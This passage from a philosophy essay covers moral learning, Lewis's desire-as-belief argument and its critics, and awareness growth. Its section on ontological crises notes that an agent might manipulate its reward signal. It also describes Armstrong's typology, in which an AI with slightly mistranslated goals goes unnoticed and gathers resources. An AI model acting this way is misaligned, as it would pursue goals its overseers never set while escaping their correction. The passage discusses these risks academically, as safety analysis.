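Tam agrees that honour was decisive, and thinks that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. Slavery's defenders in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy, while the public accepted the trade as a necessary evil that kept the nation prosperous and glorious. Both sides agreed that British honour lay in freedom, but the traders meant the freedom to buy and sell property, while the abolitionists argued that it meant freedom from arbitrary power. A famous court case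 helped the abolitionists. In 1772, Lord Mansfield ruled that an owner could not force a slave out of England, and the public took him to mean that slavery went against English tradition.

If Appiah and Tam are right, Britons abandoned the slave trade because campaigners persuaded them to adopt a different standard of honour, not because living with the trade had taught them that it was wrong. Their account suggests that Britons wanted a country they could be proud of both before and after abolition, which a defender of constant goals might welcome. But no discovery about the world showed that British honour consisted in protecting people from arbitrary power rather than in commerce, so adopting the new standard looks more like a change in what people valued than a change in their factual beliefs.

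The reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that honour mattered but thinks Appiah underestimates how much the moral arguments changed. Almost everyone had accepted slavery for millennia, including Aristotle and Aquinas, and even John Locke, the philosopher of liberty, defended it in the New World. Quakers, who later led the opposition, owned and traded slaves until they resolved to stop between 1758 and 1761. Many people in Britain, France and America first heard antislavery arguments only in the late eighteenth century, and the first antislavery societies began to appear in 1775. Appiah's claim that the arguments were old therefore fits duelling and footbinding better than slavery.

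Argument and honour may not fully explain when the British campaign began. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces its timing to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. The motives of the people involved are also hard to establish. Still, Appiah's evidence mostly concerns the campaign in Britain, while Anderson's best evidence comes from the colonies after emancipation, so honour could have helped to start an experiment from which people then learned.

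### What counts as failure?

A planter in Jamaica in the 1840s could call emancipation a failure because sugar exports had fallen, while a freed farmer on his own land could call it a success. They might agree about every fact and still disagree about whether emancipation had succeeded, because they wanted different things from it. Events can show that a principle has failed only relative to some standard, which is itself a value.

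Tyre makes this point more generally, against the critical rationalists. He imagines a student reconsidering his plan to become a doctor. The student might ask how happy he would be, how much he would earn or how many lives he would save, and each question appeals to something else he cares about. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, the argument would be valid but would not persuade him. Tyre concludes that people can criticise a goal only in terms of other goals they already hold.

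A pragmatist can accept this. Scientists also rely on some theories when they test others, as when they trust a telescope's optics to study a planet. They can test the optics too, but not at the same time as everything else. Similarly, a person can judge her career by her friendships this year and reconsider her friendships next year. Dewey thought people should hold even their best-confirmed value judgements provisionally.

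A principle can also fail by its own standard. John Stuart Mill's father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that only its amount matters. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for were achieved, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months, and could see that something had gone wrong without borrowing a standard from Bentham's opponents. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. Crooked Timber's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) quotes a demanding test for such cases, which is that a person's new conception of the good should explain both the crisis and the recovery. According to Anderson, Mill's later view that some pleasures are higher than others could explain both, while Bentham's theory could explain neither.

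Anderson adds that we can compare the people doing the judging. The planters profited from slavery and did not have to answer to the slaves, so their verdict on emancipation is suspect, like a drug company's verdict on its own drug. Freed people also knew more about their own lives. This gives an impartial observer good reason to trust the farmer over the planter, but it might not persuade a planter who did not care what happened to freed people, since he could admit that they were better off and still want his plantation to produce sugar.

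The test can also be too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the form of a value judgement as "try it, you'll like it". Aneri would probably like police work if she tried it, because the training would change what she values. Dewey himself observed that people form emotional attachments to their habits. Footbinding lasted for nearly a thousand years, and generations of women who had been through it bound their daughters' feet. People's choices are better evidence when they have lived under both arrangements and have a real choice between them. Freed people in Jamaica had lived under slavery and under freedom, and many of them left the plantations as soon as they could.

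If people test each goal against the others, they may eventually replace them all. Suppose a woman cares about wealth, fame and friendship. After living by all three, she finds that wealth has not helped her with fame or friendship, so she drops it and takes up music. Later she judges fame by friendship and music, drops it and takes up gardening. In old age she could drop friendship too, leaving none of her original goals, though she had a reason for every change. Tyre thinks that a person's reasons always lead back to the goals she was born with, but he isn't sure whether anyone could abandon all of them. If someone could, no single utility function over her original goals would describe what she wanted throughout her life.

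## Whether desires can follow beliefs about the good under Bayesian rules

If people can learn what is valuable, a rational person's desires should follow her beliefs about the good. For example, a woman who becomes convinced that a ban on fishing would be good should come to want one. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), the American philosopher David Lewis argued that desires cannot follow beliefs in the most obvious way, because a person who always wanted things exactly as much as she believed them to be good would have to break the Bayesian rules for learning.

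Graham Oddie called this argument "a massive problem for realism about value", as Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*. Realism about value is the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them.

### Jeffrey's desirability formula

Lewis used a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Savage had assigned credences to states of the world and utilities to outcomes. Jeffrey assigned both a credence and a desirability to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the different ways A could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true:

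V(A) = the sum, over all cases S, of P(S, given A) × V(A and S)

The cases must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Suppose a woman is wondering whether Parliament banned fishing last night. She values a ban at 8 if fish stocks are close to collapse and at −2 if they are healthy. If her credence given a ban is 0.6 that stocks are close to collapse, the desirability of a ban is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4.

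On the standard interpretation, which Savage suggested to Jeffrey, V(A) measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true.

### Lewis's argument

The simplest version of the argument uses a scale of desirability from 0 to 1 and has three premises:

- **Desire as belief.** A rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good, so V(A) = P(A is good).
- **Invariance.** Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
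- **Conditioning.** After learning A, her credence in any claim is her earlier credence in that claim given A.

Together they imply that A and "A is good" are independent:

1. By desire as belief, P(A is good) = V(A).
2. By invariance, V(A) stays the same after she learns A.
3. Desire as belief still holds after she learns A, so V(A) also equals her new credence that A is good.
4. By conditioning, that new credence is P(A is good, given A).
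5. Therefore P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A).

The woman must therefore be equally confident that a ban would be good whether or not she supposes that Parliament has passed one. Even if her confidence is the same in both cases today, new evidence can make it differ.

Suppose she begins with four equally likely cases:

| | The ban is good | The ban is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament has passed it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
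| Parliament has not passed it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Her credence that the ban is good is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that Parliament has passed the ban, so the two claims are independent. Then a fully reliable adviser tells her that Parliament has passed the ban, or the ban is good, or both. This rules out the case in which neither is true, and conditioning raises her credence in each of the other three cases to 1/3. The ban is good in two of these three cases, so her credence that it is good is now 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two remaining cases in which Parliament has passed it, so her credence that it is good given that it has passed is still 1/2.

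According to desire as belief, she should now desire the ban to degree 2/3. If she then hears that it has passed, her credence that it is good will fall to 1/2, and her desire for it should fall too, but invariance forbids this. Her credence falls because the ban's passing is enough to make the adviser's statement true, just as learning about the sprinkler made rain a less likely cause of the wet pavement.

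The gap can also go the other way. If the adviser had said "if Parliament has passed the ban, it is good", her credence that it is good would have risen to 2/3, but her credence given that it has passed would have risen to 1. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that the gap can be large, so requiring desires to be only roughly equal or proportional to beliefs about the good would not help. The gap is absent only in trivial cases, such as when a person was already certain about one of the two claims. Lewis thought that rational people do learn by conditioning, so he rejected desire as belief.

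Lewis presented the argument as a defence of Hume's view of motivation, but it doesn't depend on what "good" means. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) note in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, "A is good" could mean only that A would satisfy the agent's own desires. If Lewis is right, even someone who thinks this is the only kind of value cannot always desire things exactly as strongly as she believes they will satisfy her desires.

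### Does a desire survive learning that it has come true?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance because it contradicts Jeffrey's theory. They begin with a claim that is bound to be true, such as "either Parliament has banned fishing or it has not". Learning this is no news at all, so Jeffrey gave it a fixed desirability, conventionally 0. By his formula, it follows that:

P(ban) × V(ban) + P(no ban) × V(no ban) = 0

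Suppose the woman considers a ban better than no ban by 10 units. The equation then gives these values:

| Credence that Parliament has passed the ban | Desirability of a ban | Desirability of no ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −9.9 |

As she becomes certain of the ban, its desirability approaches 0. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome the news would be. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, someone who is almost certain to survive the day would not be excited to hear that she will, but would be devastated to hear that she won't. The result is similar if we measure desire by what a person would give up to make something true, since nobody would give up much for a ban that Parliament had already passed.

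Other decision theorists made the same assumption as Lewis. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey and James Joyce, in their influential books on decision theory, both accepted a thesis that implies invariance.

Lewis also argued for invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they settle every relevant question, including which things are good. In his example, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. Lewis said this would be good, because the example stipulates that pain is good. His opinion that pain is not good makes him almost certain that the example is false, but it doesn't change how he values it. If beliefs never affect the value of fully specific possibilities, then learning A cannot change the desirability of A, which is an average of such values.

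Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility this specific would have to settle whether a ban is good, whether it is good that a ban is good, and so on. It would eventually have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that a ban would be good without accepting that such peculiar claims exist.

### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009) had already shown in *Desire-as-belief revisited* how to do without such claims. They describe each possibility as a pair of all the ordinary facts and all the facts about value. Suppose an agent's credence in each pair is her credence in the ordinary facts multiplied by her credence in the facts about value. Desire as belief and invariance can then both hold for ordinary propositions, such as "Parliament has banned fishing", and continue to hold whatever ordinary facts she learns. The adviser's statement causes trouble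 only because it mixes a fact about Parliament with a claim about value.

This version of desire as belief is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that experience teaches people what is valuable. If facts and values are independent in this way, no ordinary fact can change a belief about value. A diner could not become more confident that animal suffering matters because she found a book convincing or felt distressed at a slaughterhouse. She could learn about value only from purely evaluative evidence, and it is hard to think of an example of such evidence.

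Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated, but they think invariance loses its appeal when they are. In their analogy, athletes are judged by a decathlon. A good high jumper who sprints poorly will hope that the high jump counts for a lot. If he learned that he would sprint well, he might hope that it counts for little. How much he wants a possibility to be true can therefore depend on what he believes, even if the possibility specifies how to judge athletes.

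### Two friends overboard

Giving up invariance blocks Lewis's argument, but Bradley and Stefánsson have a separate objection to the simple version of desire as belief. In their example, Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat and are about to drown. Their friends on board are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain that saving Bob would be. The friends also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only one.

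If someone's credence that saving Ann is good is 0.99, the desirability of saving her is also 0.99. The desirability of saving both Ann and a second friend should then be about 1.98, but no credence can be higher than 1. Saving both could be twice as desirable as saving Ann only if the credence that saving her is good were no higher than about 1/2. With six friends in the water, it could be no higher than 1/6.

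A defender of the simple version could deny that saving both is much more desirable than saving one. For example, if the friends had a credence of 0.9 that saving Ann is good and 0.95 that saving both is good, saving both would be only about 5% more desirable. But after rescuing Ann, they would presumably still take a considerable risk to rescue Bob.

Desire as belief fixes the utility scale by giving 0 to what is certainly not good and 1 to what is certainly good. On that scale, the friends are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an equal chance of saving both or neither. This answers another possible reply, that "twice as desirable" is meaningless because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary.

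The simple version has only two levels of goodness, so it wrongly treats confidence that something is good as a measure of how good it is. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) proposes causal decision theory as one of several ways to escape Lewis's argument. This theory evaluates acts by what they would cause, not by what they are evidence for, and invariance does fail for causal value. But a causal version with only two levels has the same problem, because saving both friends would cause about twice as much good as saving one.

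### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991) proposed a better rule in *Desire, belief and expectation*. A rational person desires something as much as its expected goodness, which allows for many degrees of goodness:

V(A) = the sum, over all degrees g, of g × P(the world is good to degree g, given A)

Suppose the friends are certain that the world will be good to degree 5 if they save only one person and to degree 10 if they save both. These outcomes then have desirabilities of 5 and 10, and the friends can be certain that saving Ann alone would be good to some extent. The One True Utility Solution similarly sets a person's utilities equal to her expectation of objective utility.

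Lewis's argument does not refute this rule, because the rule uses credences given A. In the example of the ban, suppose the world is good to degree 1 if Parliament has passed a good ban and to degree 0 if it has passed one that is not good. The desirability of the ban is then 1/2 before the woman speaks to the adviser, 1/2 afterwards, and still 1/2 once she hears that Parliament has passed it. Her overall credence that the ban is good rises to 2/3 and falls again, but the rule does not use it.

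Lewis knew of a similar proposal by Huw Price, who had suggested in 1989 that the desire for A should equal the credence that A is good given A. According to Campbell, Lewis replied that this amounts to wanting A to the extent that A makes something objectively good likely to happen. He called that view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it. He objected that it would give all rational people the same ultimate desire, which was not the form of anti-Humeanism he wanted to discuss. So even Lewis accepted that Bayesian rules allow some desires to follow beliefs about the good.

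Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept his rule. The two sides disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what makes a world good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if we group possible worlds by how desirable they are to the agent, Broome's rule follows from Jeffrey's formula. The rule is therefore very secure, but it doesn't establish whether there is any value for people to discover.

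### The condition for keeping the rule

Broome's rule still conflicts with the conventional zero point. Credences conditional on A do not change when the agent learns A, so the expected goodness of A should not change either. But in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A goes to 0 when the agent becomes certain of A.

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only if the content of claims such as "the world is good to degree 5" can change as the agent learns. When the woman's credence in the ban is 0.5, possible worlds with a ban have a desirability of 5, so "the world is good to degree 5" is true in them. Once she is certain of the ban, the same worlds have a desirability of 0, so "the world is good to degree 0" is true in them. The expected goodness of the ban is then 0, as Jeffrey's theory requires.

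Worlds with a ban are 10 units better than worlds without one throughout, so this does not make goodness depend on what people happen to believe. Only the point from which the woman measures them has moved, much as a summit is 500 metres above a climber in the morning and level with her by noon. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore think that people who believe in objective value can accept the condition. It would be a problem only for those who think that the numbers themselves are objective, and not just the comparisons they represent.

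Bradley and Stefánsson mention, but do not pursue, the option of letting the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true vary. If the woman gives worlds with a ban a fixed value of 10 and worlds without one a fixed value of 0, a ban is worth 10 to her both before and after she learns of it. Invariance is then true, and Lewis's argument against the simple version of desire as belief works. Broome's rule also works on this scale, and "good to degree 10" keeps its meaning. The simple version therefore fails whichever way we measure desirability, because the example of the friends overboard refutes it even where Lewis's argument does not. Broome's rule holds either way.

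Bradley and Stefánsson also defend a version of desire as belief that allows for many degrees of goodness but uses the agent's overall credences:

V(A) = the sum, over all degrees g, of g × P(A is good to degree g)

A natural way to make this agree with Broome's rule is to set the credence that A is good to degree g equal to the credence that the world is good to degree g, given A. But Lewis proved in 1976 that no claim with fixed content can have a credence that always equals a particular conditional credence, so Broome refused to equate the two. Bradley and Stefánsson think they can be equal if the content of "A is good to degree g" also changes as the agent learns.

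### Could "good" mean different things at different times?

Hájek and Pettit had already proposed that what "good" refers to can depend on the agent's state of mind. Lewis assumed that "A is good" is the same proposition for every agent and through every change of belief. If its content can change, the woman might still satisfy desire as belief after speaking to the adviser. Her total credence in the cases where the ban now counts as good would need to match her desire for it.

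Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it was too easy. For almost any strength of desire, the agent has a matching credence in some proposition. If she desires the ban at 1/2, that also matches her credence that a coin will land heads, but the coin is irrelevant to whether the ban is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories already give "good" or "right" a meaning that depends on the agent. In one such theory, "the ban is good" means "I approve of the ban", so its content depends on who says it and when. The usual objection is that two people who disagree about the ban would then only be reporting their own attitudes, and both could be correct. Hájek and Pettit reply that if both assume they have similar minds, a difference in attitude suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake, so they still have something to discuss.

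That reply may explain why people argue about values, but it barely supports the idea that people learn what is valuable. If "good" means "I approve of it", a woman who becomes more confident that a ban is good has learned something about her own attitudes.

Their other, more useful example is the view, held by many philosophers, that the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences. On this view, which act is right for her can change whenever she learns something, just as which act is rational can. A doctor who learns that her patient is allergic to penicillin might correctly conclude that prescribing it is no longer right. But this is compatible with a constant final goal, since she wanted to cure the patient all along.

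Bradley and Stefánsson add that Hájek and Pettit's version of desire as belief still has only two levels of goodness. The example of the friends overboard therefore refutes it even if the meaning of "good" can change.

### Campbell's objection

Campbell accepts invariance for the sake of argument but objects to the table of four cases. The table treats "the ban is good" and "Parliament has passed the ban" as separate claims that can vary independently. He argues that the desire-as-belief thesis itself rules out this independence.

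Let H be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell's proof has four main steps:

1. It is trivially true that it would be good for a good state of affairs to obtain, and trivially false that it would be good for one not to. By desire as belief, V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0.
2. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of a certain truth is P(H) × 1 + P(not H) × 0, which is P(H).
3. After learning A, the agent regards A as certain, so its desirability is her new credence in H, which is P(H, given A). By invariance, V(A) was already equal to this.
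4. By desire as belief, V(A) = P(A is good). Therefore P(A is good) = P(H, given A).

The credence that A is good is thus already conditional on A, so learning A can't change it. We can apply this to the woman by relabeling the columns of her table "a good state of affairs obtains" and "no good state of affairs obtains". If she learns that Parliament has passed the ban or a good state of affairs obtains, her credence in H rises to 2/3. But her credence in H given the ban stays at 1/2, so her credence that the ban is good does too.

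Lewis's 1976 result is a serious difficulty for this reply because it implies that no claim with a fixed content can always have the credence that "A is good" would need. Campbell concedes that Lewis could use the result against desire as belief, but says that this would be a different argument and that the result is controversial. Campbell's second step also makes the desirability of a truth that is certain vary with P(H), whereas Jeffrey held it fixed. Even if his proof succeeds, the example of the friends overboard still counts against the simple version, which has only two levels of goodness.

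### What evidence can do to a desire

Under Broome's rule, evidence can change what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose the book convinces the diner who was unsure whether animal suffering counts that it does. The expected goodness of a fish dinner then falls from 0 to −1.

She also now has a stronger desire that fish not suffer. She can want this for its own sake, and she could acquire the desire without breaking any Bayesian rule. The only connection Lewis ruled out between desires and beliefs about the good is wanting things in proportion to one's confidence that they are good. If he had ruled out every connection, nobody could rationally change a final goal the way she did. Wanting things in proportion to confidence would be a bad policy anyway, since someone who was 99% confident that a new park bench would do a little good and only 50% confident that a vaccine would do an enormous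 amount of good would want the bench more.

The rule does not require anyone to treat a particular experience as evidence about value, so it does not close Hume's gap between facts and values. A defender of constant goals can also accept the rule by interpreting it as a constant wish for whatever is good.

People who follow the rule with the same evidence might not come to want the same things, either. Campbell argues that Lewis allowed what counts as good to differ between rational agents. If so, two people could have the same credence in every proposition and always learn by conditioning, and one might still want the fishing ban while the other opposed it.

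## What happens to a utility function when new facts overturn its concepts

Broome's rule specifies how a person's desires should change with her credences, but only for possibilities she can already describe. The woman who heard about the fish experiment had already considered both the possibility that fish suffer and the possibility that they don't, and she had a utility for eating fish in each case. Other discoveries introduce possibilities that nobody had thought of, or show that the things people cared about don't exist in the form they supposed.

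An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. A utility function assigns numbers to those states, so if the agent replaces its ontology, the function may no longer apply. The AI researcher Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagined an artificial agent that describes the world using classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new description of the world may not mention atoms at all. It then has no obvious way to calculate how good any state is.

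LessWrong's entry on the term gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Her goals came from a view of life she no longer holds, so she has to rebuild her preferences around a new one. Suppose she gave a utility of 1 to a life that pleases God and 0 to one that doesn't. If she had always had some credence that there is no God, and had thought about what would matter in that case, conditioning on the new evidence would be enough. If not, she could decide that "does this life please God?" has no answer, which leaves her utility function undefined. Or she could answer "no" every time, which gives every life a utility of 0. All her acts would then have the same expected utility, so she would have no reason to choose one over another.

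An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own observations, since these stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, works this way, always trying to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that, which the agent might learn to manipulate. The believer could similarly object that she wanted to please God, not just to have a lasting feeling of having pleased him.

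### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function into the new ontology. He worked with simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Chance can affect both the move and the observation. The old and new models have different states but share the same actions and possible observations.

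The method has six steps:

1. Build a map from new states to old ones. The map gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.
2. Build a second map from old states to new ones.
3. Check that the maps preserve the effects of actions. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. It should match the new model's own prediction. Then do the same starting from the old model.
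4. Check that the maps preserve observations, so that each state makes the same observations likely as the states it maps to.
5. Measure each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Choose the pair of maps with the smallest total.
6. Apply the old utility function through the first map:

utility of a new state = the sum, over all old states, of P(old state, given the new state) × U(old state)

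The maps depend only on how the states behave, not on their names. If the two models differed only in their labels, each state would map to its exact counterpart. De Blanc expects old and new models to be fairly similar in practice, since both describe the same reality.

### Four locations that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so location 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

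His program started from random maps and adjusted them little by little to reduce the mismatch. It settled on different maps in different runs, so he reported the best result from ten. The last column of the table shows the same map applied to a different goal, which is to stand at the old location 2.

| New location | Matching old location | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old location 2 |
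|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old locations, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but not of the new middle location, which does so with a probability of only 0.276. Some information must be lost because a model with four states can't distinguish five locations.

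De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and calls it ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind and would take too much computation for large ones. It does not cover agents whose sensors or motors are replaced, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. He also raises the philosophical problem of an agent that has a single model instead of two, with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise from those to the rest.

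The corridor is an easy case because the right end looks different from everywhere else in both models. The blog post *Ontological Crises (2018)* complains more broadly that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

### How a translation can go wrong

Stuart Armstrong, who warned that an AI system might manipulate the process by which it learns values, also considered what would happen if a powerful system translated its goals badly. The AI Alignment Forum lists his informal typology among its notable posts on ontological crises. He distinguished five outcomes:

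| Outcome | Danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can no longer understand the world | None | It can't do anything, though this outcome is very unlikely |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can't affect the result | Low | Nothing it does makes any difference to its utility |
| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can affect the result | Very high | It pursues something alien, though people might notice |
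| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Maximal | People would find the change hard to notice |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | High | Some built-in precautions might survive |

The first outcome is unlikely because the AI would normally have reached the new ontology through its own observations and reasoning, so it should understand what it has found. The second could arise if the new function assigned very different values to microscopic arrangements that the AI cannot control.

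A small error can be more dangerous than a large one, because a system with a completely alien goal might give itself away, while one whose goal still looked roughly right could go unnoticed for longer. Armstrong assumes that human values are complex, so that a function can resemble them and still lead to terrible results. His "low" rating for the second outcome is questionable, because an AI that saw even a tiny chance of affecting its utility would have a reason to gather resources.

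### Do people face the same problem?

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) argued that people are in a similar position and have no known method for dealing with it. He described a robot that collects spare change around a house and has a utility function that applies to everyday objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one from particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't use a list of particles.

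Wei Dai thinks people's everyday models of the world treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing. Pain appears in these models almost as a label attached to a person, and our utility functions require that label. Selfishness is easy in such a model, because a person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. An AI that described the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

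People have known about atoms for a long time without their values breaking down. Wei Dai's explanation is that they kept their everyday ontology and their old utilities, and added a few rules for consulting physics when it helps with a prediction. He calls this clever, because nobody has to decide exactly which patterns of particles count as pain. But he doubts that this approach would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

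He also thinks there may be no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation only if it followed some principle. But evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on them. Still, he hopes that a general procedure for moving from one ontology to another, if someone found it, might solve many ethical problems at once.

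Some of his readers saw no crisis. One remarked that learning apples are made of atoms had never made them difficult to eat. Another asked for examples of serious problems in applying morality today, and a third replied with the questions of when a foetus or baby becomes able to feel pain that matters morally, and whether animals can.

Wei Dai doubts that losing faith in God is a severe case. Someone who believed in gods, herself, other people and matter still believes in the last three, so her ontology has changed much less than it would if she began to describe the world as particles. But a small change in ontology can do a lot of damage to a utility function. As one of his readers pointed out, a person might have ranked avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, and she would now have to make every choice using preferences that had hardly mattered before. Another reader thought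 it harder to learn that something is not real than to learn that it is made of smaller parts, because an apple is still there to want after physics explains what it is, while atheism offers no replacement for God.

### Why conditioning does not cover new possibilities

Decision theorists study a related problem called "awareness growth", which happens when someone comes to consider a possibility that had never occurred to them. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) point out that conditioning on new evidence can rule possibilities out but cannot add any.

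They give the example of Columbus, who could plan for drowning, turning back or reaching India but could not have planned for discovering a new continent. Their other examples include syphilis, which was a new consequence of sex for Europeans, who already knew of other venereal diseases.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, distinguishes two kinds of awareness growth. In "expansion", a person adds a possibility that was not part of any earlier one, as Columbus did. In "refinement", she splits an old possibility into finer ones. For example, someone who classified her friend Jan's politics as left or right might learn to divide each side into libertarian and authoritarian.

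Karni and Vierø propose a rule for credences called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility appears, the credences in the old ones shrink in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose Columbus had a credence of 0.5 in reaching India, 0.3 in turning back and 0.2 in drowning. If he gives a credence of 0.2 to finding a new continent, he should multiply the other three by 0.8, which makes them 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The rule does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

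Pettigrew rejects the rule. He imagines that you know nothing about Jan's politics and have a credence of 1/3 in each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still don't know how common these views are, so you might reasonably give 1/4 to each. But "liberal" now has a credence of 1/2, twice that of "conservative", although they started out equal.

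He also reports the philosopher Anna Mahtani's example against a broader version of the rule. You hear someone singing in the shower of a flat where your friend Bob is a tenant. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence is 1/2 that the singer is Bob and also 1/2 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you must keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable, you can't give any credence to the singer being the other tenant.

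### Is there a better rule?

Pettigrew looked for a replacement by adapting six arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support different rules for new possibilities. Some place no limits on a person's new credences. Others require only a weak form of the reflection principle, which permits almost anything, because a bizarre response to one discovery can balance a bizarre response to another. The two strictest arguments require nothing when she adds a new possibility, but they require her to keep her old credences when she refines an existing one, which is the rule that the case of the two kinds of liberal made implausible.

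The main obstacle is that a person can't plan for a particular possibility they haven't thought of yet. Before the fish experiment, the woman could work out what she would believe after each result. But nobody can work out in advance how they would react to the idea of a second tenant, because considering the idea already expands their awareness.

You can't keep all your old credences after an expansion, though. Suppose you realise that Jan might be a leftist, but you still have a credence of 1/3 in each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". You will think it fair to pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, and the same for the other two. The three bets cost £3 in total. You get £3 back if one of the three is true and nothing if Jan is a leftist, so you can lose money but can't gain any.

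Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth can deprive old credences of their authority. This tends to happen when a person realises that she would have started with different credences if she had known of the new possibility. Usually only some of her credences are affected. Someone who learns that Jan might be a leftist, for example, has no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

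### What happens to the utilities?

Karni and Vierø assume that a person ranks lotteries over the old outcomes the same way before and after her awareness grows. A ranking of lotteries fixes a utility function apart from its zero and unit, so they are in effect assuming that a discovery adds new outcomes to the function and leaves the utilities of the old ones constant. That seems right for syphilis. A European who learned of the disease might change his behaviour, but he had no reason to change how much he valued money, children or his health.

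The assumption leaves open what utility the new outcome should have. It also can't help the believer, because she has lost the outcomes in which she pleases God. Her case suggests extending Pettigrew's point from credences to utilities. If she would have cared about different things had she grown up without the idea of God, she may no longer think her old utilities worth following.

A person can prepare for some of this in a general way. Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory in which people assign utility to consequences that they can't yet imagine and that may not exist. Suppose a sailor values staying at home at 2. She thinks a voyage has a 0.9 chance of ending in a way she can describe, with an average utility of 3, and a 0.1 chance of ending in a way she can't. If she assigns the unknown ending a utility of u, the voyage is worth 2.7 + 0.1u, so she should go if u is above −7. She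 can use u to decide whether to sail, but not to work out how to value a new continent if she finds one.

### Translating a goal or choosing a new one

A reader of Wei Dai's post argued that in these cases the goal survives and only needs translating into the new concepts. The world produces a person's everyday picture of it, and she uses that picture to judge things. Together, these two steps form a single process that starts with the world and ends with a value judgement. Her preferences were therefore about the physical world all along, though she didn't know how to describe it in physical terms. On this view, for example, someone who wants an apple has always wanted a certain arrangement of atoms.

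This works well when the new theory explains the old concept. Quantum physics can still predict what a thermometer will read, so the agent with the temperature goal can keep using thermometers. Only the way the agent writes down its utility function has changed, so a defender of constant goals can count the function as constant.

The other reading is that several translations fit the old goal equally well, so choosing one requires a new value judgment. Even the corridor example allows this reading, since de Blanc admits that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the right end. In the old corridor, location 4 was both the right end and three steps from the left end. The old utility function gave it a utility of 1 without specifying which of these facts mattered.

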